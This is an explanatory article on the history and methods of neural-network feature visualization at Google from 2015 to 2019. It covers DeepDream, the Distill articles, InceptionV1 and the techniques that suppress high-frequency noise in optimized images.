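# Feature Visualization, the Lucid Library and the Distill Journal at Google Brain, 2015 to 2019

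## What did the Google researchers want to see inside a neural network?

Feature visualization is a family of methods for finding out what the parts of an artificial neural network respond to. A researcher picks one part of a trained network, and an optimization program gradually alters an image until that part responds strongly. The finished image represents what the part detects. Many researchers call the technique activation maximization. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) compare it to the way neuroscientists study a brain cell by searching for the stimulus that makes it fire most strongly. Between 2015 and 2019, a small group of people at Google, several of them in the company's deep-learning research team, Google Brain, used the technique to make images for every feature detector in a large image classifier. They published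 most of the results in Distill, a web journal, and released their code as a library named Lucid.

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "banana" or "Labrador retriever". Engineers train a modern classifier by feeding it millions of labeled photographs and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it labels most photographs correctly. The rules it uses to decide are somewhere in those weights, and nobody wrote them down. In *Inceptionism*, the blog post that began the Google work, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) admitted that researchers understood "surprisingly little of why certain models work and others don't".

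Their worry was partly practical, because a good score on test photographs does not prove that a classifier has learned the right features. Somebody who trains one on forks hopes that it will learn to look for the handle and the two to four tines and ignore color and size. For the label "dumbbell", the pictures generated from one of their networks always showed a muscular arm attached to the weight. Mordvintsev and his co-authors suspected that the training photographs had never included a dumbbell without an arm holding it, though they did not report checking the photographs. Accuracy figures alone would hardly have led them to suspect this, since a classifier that relies on arms would presumably do well on photographs of people lifting weights.

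### How an image becomes a score

A computer stores a color photograph as a block of numbers. If the photograph is 224 pixels high and 224 wide, the block holds 224 × 224 × 3 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A convolutional network passes this block through a series of layers, each with a set of filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, perhaps three positions high and three wide. At every position, the layer multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights, adds the products and a constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. The result, called an activation, is max(0, w·p + b), where p is the patch of numbers under the filter, w the weights and b the constant. Broadly, the better the patch matches the filter's pattern, the larger the activation.

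The layer applies each filter at every position, so a filter whose weights detect vertical edges detects them in the corner of a photograph as well as in the middle. Each filter produces a grid of activations, one per position, called a channel. A layer with dozens or hundreds of filters produces a stack of these grids, which the next layer treats as an image with that many values at each position instead of three. The next layer's filters can respond to combinations of the patterns that earlier channels detected, and each covers more of the original photograph. Google Research's short announcement of the 2017 work, *Feature Visualization* (2017), describes this progression in one classifier, with edges first, then textures, patterns and parts of objects.

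Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, picture the output of a layer as a cube. Two of its axes are positions in the image, and the third runs through the channels. A single cell of the cube is a neuron, meaning one channel at one position. A slice that holds one channel fixed and takes in all the positions shows where in the photograph that channel's pattern turned up. A column that holds the position fixed and runs through all the channels is an activation vector, a list of everything the layer detected at that spot. (Researchers in this field often say "neuron" for a whole channel, which makes some of their counts look odd.)

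Most of this work studied InceptionV1, an image classifier that *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced under the name GoogLeNet. Olah, Satyanarayan and their co-authors chose it because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful. It learned from ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. The version that researchers used for an annual competition has 1,000 classes, some of them very similar, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. A group of seven networks, six of which had exactly the InceptionV1 design, won the competition's classification task in 2014.

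The network has 22 layers of weights. Eighteen of them sit in nine blocks, two to a block, and the researchers named the blocks mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a through mixed4e, mixed5a and mixed5b. They usually call each block a layer, so the network can also seem to have only about ten layers. Within a block, 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters work side by side on the same input, along with a pooling path that keeps only the largest activation in each small neighborhood. The block stacks their outputs together. The output of mixed4c, roughly halfway through the network, is a grid of 14 by 14 positions with 512 channels. Of these channels, 128 come from the 1×1 filters, 256 from the 3×3 filters, 64 from the 5×5 filters and 64 from the pooling path. That makes 196 activation vectors of 512 numbers each, or 100,352 neurons, for every photograph.

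Further pooling steps between some of the blocks halve the grid's width and height, so the cube grows narrower and deeper toward the end. Mixed5b has a grid of only 7 by 7 but 1,024 channels. The network averages each channel over its 49 positions, then computes a raw score for every class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the 1,024 averages. The last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing the result by the total over all 1,000 classes. The probabilities add up to one, so each depends on every logit, and a class can become more probable merely because the logits of other classes have fallen.

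The numbers at the start of this process represent colors, and those at the end are probabilities for labels, but a person can't read any meaning from the numbers in between. When Olah and Satyanarayan announced Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) on the company's open-source blog, they gave "neuron 538 fired a little bit" as an example of what people normally learned from inspecting the middle layers. The article said that even experts could do little with that kind of information.

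### Changing the image instead of the network

To give such a neuron a meaning, the group used gradients, which neural networks already rely on in training. A gradient is a list of rates of change. During training, the computer calculates how quickly the error would change if it nudged each weight, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Backpropagation, the procedure that finds these rates, works backward from the output through the layers and can continue to the input pixels. The gradient with respect to the input gives, for each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 color photograph, the rate at which a chosen quantity inside the network would change if that number changed.

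Suppose a program is adjusting an image to increase the activation of one neuron, and the activation's rate of change with respect to one pixel's green value is 0.3. Raising that green value by 0.01 will then raise the activation by about 0.003. Changing one pixel has a tiny effect, but the program can adjust all the pixels at once, each in the direction that raises the activation, then compute a new gradient and repeat. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. The starting image is often random noise, and after hundreds or thousands of steps the result may look nothing like it.

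The idea predates the Google work. Erhan, Bengio, Courville and Vincent, at the University of Montreal, applied it in 2009 to networks that had learned without labels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million labeled images. They searched for the image I that maximizes S(I) − λ‖I‖², where S(I) is the logit of a class and λ sets how heavily the second term penalizes extreme pixel values. They started from a blank image and obtained ghostly images that each combined several aspects of a class.

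They also had to decide which number to increase. Simonyan and his co-authors used a class's logit, its score before the softmax turns it into a probability, because the program can raise the probability just by suppressing rival classes. When they tried the probability, the pictures were less distinct. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) had the same experience four years later in *Feature Visualization* but were less sure of the reason. They suggested that the softmax might simply make the optimization harder.

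The same method works for any part of the cube. To draw a neuron, the program maximizes the activation of one cell. To draw a channel, it maximizes that channel's activations over all positions together, which is how Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made most of their pictures. They also searched the training photographs for those that activate a channel most, which they call dataset examples. They argue that optimization separates what causes a channel to respond from what merely tends to accompany the cause. If a channel responds to a dog's ear, the photographs will show whole dogs, and nobody can tell from them whether the channel responded to the ear, the fur or the lawn behind. The argument is sound if the program produces a readable image, but the Google researchers knew from the start that optimization alone mostly produces noise.

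### What a unit detects, and what caused an output

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert divided the young field into two kinds of inquiry, feature visualization and attribution. Feature visualization produces a picture of the image pattern that makes part of a network, such as a channel, respond. The picture does not concern any particular photograph or show whether the channel matters to the final label. Attribution estimates how much each input or hidden unit contributed to a particular output, so it can help explain why a given photograph received the label "Labrador retriever". The terminology was still loose in 2017, and they noted that some earlier publications had used "feature visualization" to mean attribution.

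Both inquiries can start from the same gradient. Simonyan and his co-authors showed this in 2013, when they took the gradient of a class's logit at a real photograph and, instead of changing the photograph, displayed the size of the gradient at each pixel as a saliency map. The bright pixels are those where a small change would move the score most, and they should lie on the object. Simonyan and his co-authors tested this by using the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet competition, though the network's training data had not marked where objects were. Their method failed on 46.4 percent of the test images, against 29.9 percent for the winner, whose system had learned from marked locations. The maps do indicate an object's position, but only roughly.

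The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a unit, which differs from how much the unit contributed. A channel could strongly influence the "Labrador retriever" score yet be inactive in the photograph at hand. The 2018 article therefore defines a neuron's attribution to a logit as its activation times the rate at which the logit rises with that activation. If a floppy-ear channel has an activation of 4 at some position, and the "Labrador retriever" logit rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation, the attribution is 2.

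For mixed5b, this attribution is exact up to a constant, because only averaging and a weighted sum lie between that layer and the logits. For earlier layers, it treats a nonlinear relationship as linear, and the error can be large. Olah, Satyanarayan and their co-authors thought that no existing attribution method was quite right, and they picked a simple one, expecting others to replace it.

Attribution can show that channel 538 tipped the decision, but a reader learns very little from this without knowing what the channel detects. A picture of the channel shows what it detects, but not whether it affected the decision.

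### The publications and their authors, 2015 to 2019

What the researchers wanted to see changed over the four years. In 2015 Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka made images for whole classes and whole layers. They released the code two weeks later in *DeepDream* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), after programmers and artists had asked how the pictures were made. The 2017 article moved to single channels. By 2018 Olah and Satyanarayan thought it had left out something important: how the neurons "actually connect to what the network does in practice". Their article that year combined the pictures with attribution. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong, Schubert and colleagues, 2019) then moved from single photographs to the combinations of neurons that fire together across a million of them.

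"Google Brain" is a convenient but inexact label for the group. In 2015 Mordvintsev and Tyka signed as software engineers at Google and Olah as a software engineering intern, and none of them mentioned the Brain team. By March 2018 Olah was a research scientist on that team and Satyanarayan was a visiting researcher there. Mordvintsev, whom the 2017 article lists under Google Research, was not on the team, but much of the work began with him. The articles' contribution statements credit him with the code used for all the 2017 experiments and with the 2015 prototype interfaces that led to the 2018 article.

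A year later the group had split between two companies. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* lists Olah and Schubert at the AI laboratory OpenAI, and Carter, Armstrong and Johnson at Google. Carter signed Google's announcement, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, 2019), as a software engineer at Google AI, while VentureBeat's news report *OpenAI and Google detail activation atlases, a technique for visualizing AI decision-making* describes Carter as a Google Brain scientist.

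The main publications, with their authors in the order printed, are these:

- June 18, 2015: *Inceptionism: Going Deeper into Neural Networks*, on Google's research blog, by Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka.
- July 1, 2015: *DeepDream - a code example for visualizing Neural Networks*, on the same blog, by the same three.
- November 7, 2017: *Feature Visualization*, in Distill, by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert.
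- March 6, 2018: *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, in Distill, by Chris Olah, Arvind Satyanarayan, Ian Johnson, Shan Carter, Ludwig Schubert, Katherine Ye and Alexander Mordvintsev. Google released the Lucid library on the same day.
- March 6, 2019: *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, in Distill, by Shan Carter, Zan Armstrong, Ludwig Schubert, Ian Johnson and Chris Olah.

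## How did DeepDream work, and what did it reveal?

The idea behind DeepDream was six years old when Google published its pictures. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits or tiny patches of photographs, then searched for the input of a fixed overall magnitude that would activate one unit most. They started the search from nine random images and were surprised that most of the runs ended at roughly the same pattern. Simonyan and colleagues later used the same method to draw whole classes. Both groups began with an image that showed nothing and chose in advance which unit or class to draw. With DeepDream, the user usually starts with a photograph and picks only a layer, and the program strengthens whatever that layer already detects in it.

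### The algorithm

Google released the code as a notebook, a document that mixes explanation with code the reader can run. Its title is *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, after the software framework that runs the network. The network is InceptionV1 unless the user substitutes another, and the default layer is mixed4c. The program repeats a short cycle:

1. Shift the image by a random distance, up to 32 pixels horizontally and vertically. Whatever falls off one edge reappears at the opposite edge.
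2. Run the image through the network as far as the chosen layer and record the activations.
3. Compute, by backpropagation, how fast the sum of the squared activations would grow with each pixel value.
4. Divide this gradient by its average size, multiply it by 1.5 and add the result to the image.
5. Shift the image back and clip any value that has left the range from 0 to 255.

The random shift is one of several techniques that keep an optimized image from turning into noise. Step 4 sets the average change to a pixel value at 1.5 per cycle, whatever the size of the gradient. Without this step, a layer with large activations would change the photograph drastically, and one with small activations would barely change it.

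The notebook's text gives the objective as the layer's "L2 norm", the square root of the sum of the squares, but the code uses the gradient of half the sum of the squares. The two gradients differ only in size, which step 4 discards, so the pictures are the same.

If the program worked at only one scale, the added details would all be about the same size, because each channel responds to patterns within a patch of limited size. The program therefore makes three smaller copies of the photograph, each 1.4 times smaller than the one before, for a total of four sizes, or octaves. The sky photograph in the notebook measures 1,024 by 575 pixels, and its smallest copy about 373 by 210. The program runs ten cycles on this copy, then subtracts the untouched version to isolate the added detail. It enlarges that detail, adds it to the next larger copy and runs ten more cycles, and so on up to full size.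 A shape 100 pixels wide in the smallest copy ends up about 274 pixels wide in the finished picture, with smaller shapes drawn on top of it in later rounds.

### Why squaring amplifies what is already there

DeepDream maximizes half the sum of the squared activations in a layer. The derivative of ½a² is a, so a neuron's influence on the image is proportional to its current activation, a. If the program maximized the plain sum instead, every active neuron would count equally. For each pixel value x, the gradient is Σ a · (∂a/∂x), where the sum is over all neurons in the layer and ∂a/∂x is the rate at which a changes with x.

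Suppose a wisp of cloud gives a bird channel an activation of 3 and a wheel channel an activation of 1. A small change to the pixels that flattens a curve would raise the bird channel by 0.1 and lower the wheel channel by 0.1. The change leaves the sum of the activations at 4, so a program maximizing the sum would not make it. A program maximizing half the sum of the squares would, because the change raises that objective by about 3 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.2. The activations are then 3.1 and 0.9, and the same change adds about 0.22 the next time. After ten such changes the activations are 4 and 0. The sum is still 4, but half the sum of the squares has risen from 5 to 8.

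DeepDream weights each channel by its own activation, so a wheel channel with zero activation has no influence. DeepDream therefore can't deliberately add a wheel to a photograph in which no wheel neuron responds, although one might become active as a side effect of other changes. In the June 2015 post, Mordvintsev and colleagues phrased the objective as an instruction to the network: "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" If a cloud slightly resembles a bird, DeepDream makes it look more like one, which raises the bird activations and gives them more weight in the next cycle.

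The notebook then runs the whole program on its own output 100 times, enlarging the picture by about 5 percent after each run. The original photograph soon stops mattering, partly because 100 enlargements would leave only about six pixels' width of the original sky inside the frame. Some patterns appear far more often than others. The notebook attributes this to "basins of attraction", a few end states toward which many different starting images drift.

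A later version of *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* lets the user steer the process with a second picture, called the guide. At each position in the photograph, the program searches the guide for the activation vector that best matches the photograph's own. It measures the match with the dot product, multiplying the two vectors channel by channel and adding the results. It then uses the guide's activations as the weights instead of the photograph's. With a picture of flowers as the guide, the sky gains flower-like details without any need to train a new network.

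### What the pictures revealed

The main claim of the June post was that higher layers detect more abstract features. When Mordvintsev and colleagues enhanced a lower layer, they got strokes and simple ornaments, and when they enhanced a higher one, they got complex features or whole objects. They fairly described this as a "qualitative sense" of how abstract a layer's features are, since they measured nothing. Anyone could easily check the claim with the code by running the same image of the sky through mixed4c and through a set of filters in mixed3b, as the notebook does.

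The photograph also affected the result. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. But the objects themselves came from the training data. Animals appeared in clouds because the network had learned mostly from pictures of animals. Mordvintsev told the art blogger Jason Bailey that dog faces were so common because ImageNet has 120 categories of dog breeds, which biases the training data strongly toward dogs. Bailey (2019), in *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years*, also reports what happened when people used the same algorithm with other networks. A network trained on MIT's collection of photographs of places produced architecture and landscapes. One that the artist Mario Klingemann trained on album covers, with "skull" among its categories, tended to turn faces into skulls.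 These comparisons are informal, but they are the best evidence in the episode that the pictures reflect what a network has learned.

Some of the press took the dogs for mistakes. Popular Science's *Now You Can Turn Your Photos Into Computerized Nightmares With ‘Deep Dream’* said that Google's program "sometimes gets things wrong, finding random dog faces". But a weak response in a dog channel is not a misclassification. InceptionV1 may well label the original photograph correctly, and the dog's face appears only because another program changed the pixels over forty cycles to strengthen that response.

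The dumbbells came from a different procedure in the same post. To draw a class, Mordvintsev and colleagues started from random noise and changed it to raise the classifier's response for one label, much as Simonyan's group had done. They reported that this "doesn't work very well" unless the program also makes the image statistically resemble natural photographs, for instance by keeping neighboring pixels correlated. With that constraint they obtained recognizable bananas, and they concluded that a network trained only to tell images apart also holds much of the information needed to generate them. The network does hold some of that information, but part of the photographic look came from the constraint.

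All the dumbbells had arms attached, so the researchers concluded that the network had "failed to completely distill the essence of a dumbbell". The pictures are good evidence that arm-like patterns raise the dumbbell score, since the program kept the patterns that did so, but they don't show that the classifier needs the arm. Suppose a photograph of a bare dumbbell on a rack gets a dumbbell logit of 12, a photograph of a dumbbell in somebody's hand gets 15, and the strongest rival class gets 8 in both cases. The classifier labels both photographs correctly, but the optimization still draws an arm because the arm raises the dumbbell logit.

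The picture also doesn't show why the network learned the association, or whether an arm alone would be labeled "dumbbell". Finding out would require counting the arms in the training photographs, or comparing the network's scores for the same dumbbell with and without an arm. The post describes no such test, and although it says visualization can help correct "these kinds of training mishaps", it gives no example of a corrected network. In 2019 the group did test some of the correlations it had found with activation atlases. Even a picture of a perfect four-tined fork would have been weak evidence that the network had learned the right features, because the optimization finds only one of many high-scoring images. The classifier might still have been relying on tablecloths in real photographs.

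### DeepDream as art

Mordvintsev told Bailey that he woke from a nightmare one night in May 2015 and at 2:00 a.m. tried an experiment he had been considering for a while. He wanted to use a neural network to add detail to a real image, as in software that sharpens low-resolution photographs. He was not trying to make art or, at first, to explain neural networks. The network did add details, "but not the ones I expected". The exact night is uncertain. The historian of science Arthur I. Miller, who interviewed him for the book *The Artist in the Machine*, dates it to May 18 and writes that he finished a report at 2:00 a.m., rather than starting work then. But one of the images that Bailey published is dated May 16.

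By Miller's account, Mordvintsev was then working in Zurich on SafeSearch, which keeps spam and pornography out of Google's search results, and studied neural networks on the side. In one of his first pictures, a photograph of a cat became a beast with extra eyes on its head and haunches and dog features all over its body. He posted several pictures on an internal Google site, expecting nobody to notice for a while, but it was still afternoon at the company's headquarters in California, and they spread quickly.

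The public responded just as quickly. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED, in *Inside the Profoundly Creepy Dreams of Google's Neural Net*, counted 2,324 comments on the June post, one of which asked "Should I be scared?" After the code came out, websites appeared for people who couldn't program. One offered a choice between "a nap" and "a night's sleep", which set how long the photograph stayed in the feedback loop. Programmers soon rewrote DeepDream in many languages and frameworks, as Tyka (2016) recalled in *Exploring the Intersection of Art and Machine Intelligence*, and artists such as Memo Akten and Gene Kogan began experimenting with it. In February 2016 Google and the Gray Area Foundation for the Arts exhibited and auctioned 29 works in San Francisco, with the proceeds going to the foundation. The most expensive sold for as much as $8,000, according to a Wall Street Journal report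 cited by Brueck (2016) in *Google's Computers Are Making Thousands as Artists*.

Bailey thought free access had ruined the style, since within a month or so everybody had seen it and it had become kitsch. Mordvintsev disagreed. People had written to him that they had gone into machine learning, or even started a doctorate, because of DeepDream. He also thought Bailey had given up on the pictures too early. Mordvintsev said he had recently gone back to the same network and found "a beautiful universe of patterns it can synthesize if you are more selective".

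### From a layer to a channel

DeepDream's lack of selectivity was also a problem for research. A picture made from mixed4c combines the contributions of 512 channels, weighted by how strongly a particular photograph activated them. If a bird appears in the clouds, nobody can tell from the picture whether one channel detects birds or separate channels for beaks, feathers and wings produced it together.

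In their 2017 article *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert treated DeepDream as one of several objectives. They wrote a neuron as `layer[x, y, z]`, where x and y give the position and z the channel. A channel is `layer[:, :, z]`, with the colons selecting every position, and the DeepDream objective is `layer[:, :, :]`, which covers every position and channel. They used this objective to study a layer as a whole.

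In the cloud example, choosing the wheel channel gives it a weight of 1 and the bird channel a weight of 0, however much the cloud looks like a bird. The program then changes the image to activate the wheel channel more strongly. Researchers could also start from random noise instead of a photograph, so the result depended far less on the starting image. However, this method required many more pictures, because each channel needed its own and mixed4c alone has 512 channels.

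## Why does optimizing an image for a channel produce noise, and how is the noise suppressed?

DeepDream starts from a photograph, which keeps the image coherent over forty cycles. A program that visualizes a single channel starts from random noise and runs for thousands of steps without a photograph to give the image structure. The result depends on the quantity the program maximizes and, even more, on the methods that keep the image from turning into speckle.

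### Objectives for neurons, channels and classes

Apart from DeepDream's objective, *Feature Visualization* lists four quantities to maximize. Let h(x, y, z) be the activation at position (x, y) in channel z of the chosen layer, and let S(k) be the logit of class k. The program searches for the image that makes one of these as large as possible:

- Neuron: h(x, y, z), at one position.
- Channel: Σ h(x, y, z), summed over all positions x and y.
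- Class logit: S(k).
- Class probability: exp S(k) / Σ exp S(j), where the sum runs over all 1,000 classes j.

The channel objective gives every position the same weight, so optimization tends to spread the pattern across the whole image. The program can also minimize a channel, as long as it reads the value before the layer replaces negative values with zero. *Learned Features*, a chapter of an online textbook, shows both results for channel 484 of mixed4d. Maximizing the channel produces wheels, and minimizing it produces something that seems to have eyes.

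Optimizing a class's logit gives better pictures than optimizing its probability. The standard explanation is still that of Simonyan and colleagues, that a program can raise a probability by lowering the scores of rival classes. Suppose only "Siberian husky" and "Eskimo dog" have appreciable scores and their logits are equal, so each has a probability p of 0.5. The husky's probability rises at a rate of p(1 − p) = 0.25 per unit added to its own logit, and at the same rate per unit taken from the Eskimo dog's. A furry face that raises both logits equally leaves the husky's probability unchanged. The program will therefore draw whatever distinguishes the two breeds, which may not look much like a dog.

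There is also some numerical support for the other explanation, that the softmax is an obstacle to the optimizer. If random noise gives all 1,000 classes the same logit, each probability is 0.001, and its derivative with respect to its own logit is 0.001 × 0.999, about a thousandth of the derivative when the logit is maximized directly. Researchers working on adversarial examples had avoided this problem by maximizing the logarithm of the probability, S(k) − log Σ exp S(j), whose derivative is 1 − p, or 0.999 in the same case. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert tried this and found it no better than the raw probability. That result favors the standard explanation, since the logarithm removes the tiny gradients but keeps the competition between classes.

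They also noted that the problem goes away when a strong enough constraint keeps the image realistic. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) used such a constraint in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*. When they maximized the logits, their pictures of Indian and African elephants were almost indistinguishable. In a preliminary trial with probabilities, the two classes showed distinctive patterns that they could not yet fully interpret.

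### Why not just search the photographs?

Searching the training photographs for those that most activate a channel would avoid the noise, but it would not show whether the channel responds to a dog's ear or to the lawn behind the dog. Optimization starts from random noise and adds a green texture only if the texture raises the activation. If the optimized image for a lawn mower unit contains grass, that is evidence that the unit responds to grass, as Nguyen and colleagues argue.

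Optimization also works when nobody knows what data a network learned from. It can show how an image would have to change to activate a second neuron as well, and it can be repeated on copies of the network saved during training. Nguyen and colleagues repeated it on saved copies for the class "swimming trunks". Early in training, the images showed people against a blue ocean, but by around 300,000 steps they had gradually changed to show the garment itself.

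However, the causal argument holds only if everything in the picture is there because it raised the activation. If the program also has to make the image look natural, some of the content may come from that requirement instead. But without such a requirement, nobody can interpret the picture.

### Where the noise comes from

Without constraints, the program fills the image with fine speckle to which the network responds strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert called the result "a kind of neural network optical illusion". Tuning the step size carefully doesn't help. If the program runs long enough, some of what the neuron genuinely detects usually appears, but the speckle dominates. Engineers call such patterns high-frequency because the brightness changes from one pixel to the next. A sky that shades slowly from top to bottom is a low-frequency pattern.

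The speckle is closely related to adversarial examples, which are photographs altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels them. *Learned Features* points out that the procedures are nearly the same. Both follow the gradient to activate a unit, but an adversarial example starts from a photograph and raises the score of a wrong class. Many tiny changes can add up to a large effect. In the earlier example, raising one green value by 0.01 added only 0.003 to an activation. If all 150,528 values in the image had equally strong effects, some upward and some downward, shifting each by 0.01 in its favorable direction would add about 450, as long as the network behaved roughly linearly. The favorable direction can differ from one pixel to the next, so the combined change looks like noise. Neighboring pixels in photographs usually have similar colors, so training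 hardly exposes the network to such patterns.

Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, traced part of the speckle to the network layers that shrink the grid. One such layer is a strided convolution, in which the filter moves two positions at a time instead of one. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, give the example of a 16 × 16 image made entirely of ones and a 2 × 2 filter whose weights are 1, 1, 1 and −1. With this stride, each pixel meets just one of the four weights. The gradient of the summed output is therefore 1 for three pixels in every 2 × 2 block and −1 for the other, a pattern that repeats every two pixels even though the image is uniform. If the filter moved one position at a time, every pixel away from the border would meet all four weights, and the gradient there would be 2 everywhere.

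Larger filters overlap unevenly. The first layer of InceptionV1 has 7 × 7 filters that move two pixels at a time, so a pixel falls under a filter 9, 12 or 16 times, depending on its row and column. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah wrote that some neurons get many times the gradient of their neighbors "basically arbitrarily". They attributed a less regular kind of speckle to max pooling, which during backpropagation sends the entire gradient to the largest activation in each neighborhood and none to the others.

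*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) later measured the effect in ResNet50, a 50-layer classifier. The share of high frequencies in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained copy of the network showed a similar trend, so at least this part of the noise does not depend on what a network has learned. Replacing max pooling with average pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly over the neighborhood, made the gradients contain much less high-frequency noise.

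Pooling and strides explain only part of why the patterns form. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) connects the patterns with networks' sensitivity to adversarial examples. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah suspected that uneven gradients might worsen that sensitivity but did not investigate it. In 2017 Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that they did not fully understand why the patterns form.

### Penalizing high frequencies

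The most direct remedy is to make high frequencies costly. Total variation, which Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced to this field in 2015, adds up the differences between neighboring pixels:

TV = Σ |x(i+1, j) − x(i, j)| + |x(i, j+1) − x(i, j)|

The program then maximizes the activation minus λ times the total variation, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 5, while the smooth row 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 has a total variation of 1. Speckle therefore remains only if it increases the activation by more than it increases the penalty.

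Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect. Suppose the blur replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbor's. The alternating row becomes 0.5 everywhere except at its ends, which removes the speckle in one step. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and a blur multiplies the strength a of each wave by a factor that falls as the frequency rises. A penalty of ½ca² also scales the wave, because a gradient step of size η changes a to (1 − ηc)a. Blurring is therefore equivalent to a penalty whose weight c increases with frequency.

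Both methods also damage real detail. A sharp edge, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, becomes 0, 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1, 1 after one blur and gets softer with every further step. Total variation is 1 for both a sharp edge and a gradual ramp, but the penalty adds up over every edge in a picture. Fur or a picket fence has many edges and can be penalized as much as noise. The picture for a channel that detects fur will then be smeared, and a faint outline that adds little to the activation may vanish. *Feature Visualization* describes a partial improvement, the bilateral filter, which blurs an image but preserves its edges. Another option is to reduce high frequencies in the gradient rather than in the image, so that fine detail can still build up if it appears consistently in the gradient.

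### Transforming the image at every step

Transformation robustness suppresses the speckle by randomly shifting, scaling or rotating the image before each step. The speckle is fragile, so only patterns that still activate the channel after these changes can build up.

Shifting the image by even one pixel helps. With the filter of Herdt and colleagues, the shift moves the −1 in the gradient to a different pixel. The average over the four possible shifts of zero or one pixel in each direction is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5 at every pixel, so the checkerboard disappears. Herdt and colleagues use this average to clean up gradients. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah had already found that DeepDream produces severe artifacts when the network stays at a fixed position and milder ones when the position changes at each step.

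For most of the pictures in the 2017 article, the program took 2,560 steps with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size separately for each number it changes, at a learning rate of 0.05. At every step it applied these transformations in order:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artifacts at the edges.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor chosen at random from 1, 0.975, 1.025, 0.95 and 1.05.
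4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees chosen at random from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

At the edge of an image 224 pixels wide, a rotation of 5 degrees moves a detail by about 10 pixels, and an enlargement of 5 percent moves it by about 6. A drawing of an eye 40 pixels wide still looks like an eye after these changes, but a pattern that depends on the exact arrangement of single pixels no longer activates the channel strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that even small transformations were very effective, especially when combined with some general control of high frequencies. Unlike a blur, the transformations keep an edge sharp if the channel still responds to it when it is slightly moved or rotated.

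### Learned priors

The constraints described so far are simple rules about what images look like. A learned prior replaces them with a second network trained on real photographs. Nguyen and colleagues used a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. It had learned to reconstruct photographs from the 4,096 activations in one of the last layers of CaffeNet, an eight-layer classifier. Its training rewarded reconstructions that resembled the original photograph, caused similar activations inside CaffeNet, and fooled another network that was learning to tell reconstructions from real photographs.

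To visualize a unit, the program holds the generator G and the classifier fixed and adjusts the code y. It maximizes h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖, where h is the unit's activation and λ is 0.005. Backpropagation runs from the unit through the classifier to the image, then through the generator to the code. The program can therefore produce only images that the generator can draw, which excludes most noise. The resulting pictures looked far more realistic than any earlier ones.

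Nguyen and colleagues tested whether much of that realism came from the generator. They trained three new classifiers on 2,000 classes each, half with normal photographs and half with altered ones. One classifier's altered photographs had their quarters rearranged at random, another's had their color channels swapped, and the third's were blurry. For the altered classes, the same generator produced cut-up objects, wrong colors and washed-out details, so it does not impose normal photographs on every unit.

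But there is also evidence in the same work that the generator matters. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the classifier but switched to generators trained on CaffeNet's convolutional layers, the pictures showed repeated fragments instead of coherent objects. Picture quality also dropped for InceptionV1, and further for ResNet. Both designs are less similar to CaffeNet's, but both networks are also deeper, which might explain the drop. The experiment with altered photographs shows that, in general, the pictures reflect the classifier to some extent, but it can't show which details of a particular picture came from the classifier and which from the generator.

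This undermines the argument about the lawn mower. The generator learned from ImageNet photographs, in which mowers presumably often stand on grass. If it can hardly draw a mower without a lawn, grass will appear in the image even if the unit ignores it, and the generator will have reintroduced the correlation that optimization was supposed to remove.

### Between noise and photographs

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert placed all these methods on a spectrum. At one end is unconstrained optimization, which produces adversarial examples. At the other is searching the dataset for examples, and a learned prior moves closer to that end as it models the photographs better. With weak constraints, the content of a picture is there because it activates the channel, but it may never occur in real use. With strong constraints, the picture resembles real images but may include things that merely appear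 alongside what activates the channel. Their own pictures lie in the middle, because they used random transformations and an image encoding that suppresses high frequencies, but no learned prior.

How strongly to constrain the image depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a classifier associates dumbbells with arms should avoid learned priors, because a generator trained on the same photographs might add an arm even if the classifier had not learned the association. For a late-layer channel that detects something complicated, a weak constraint may produce an image that nobody can interpret.

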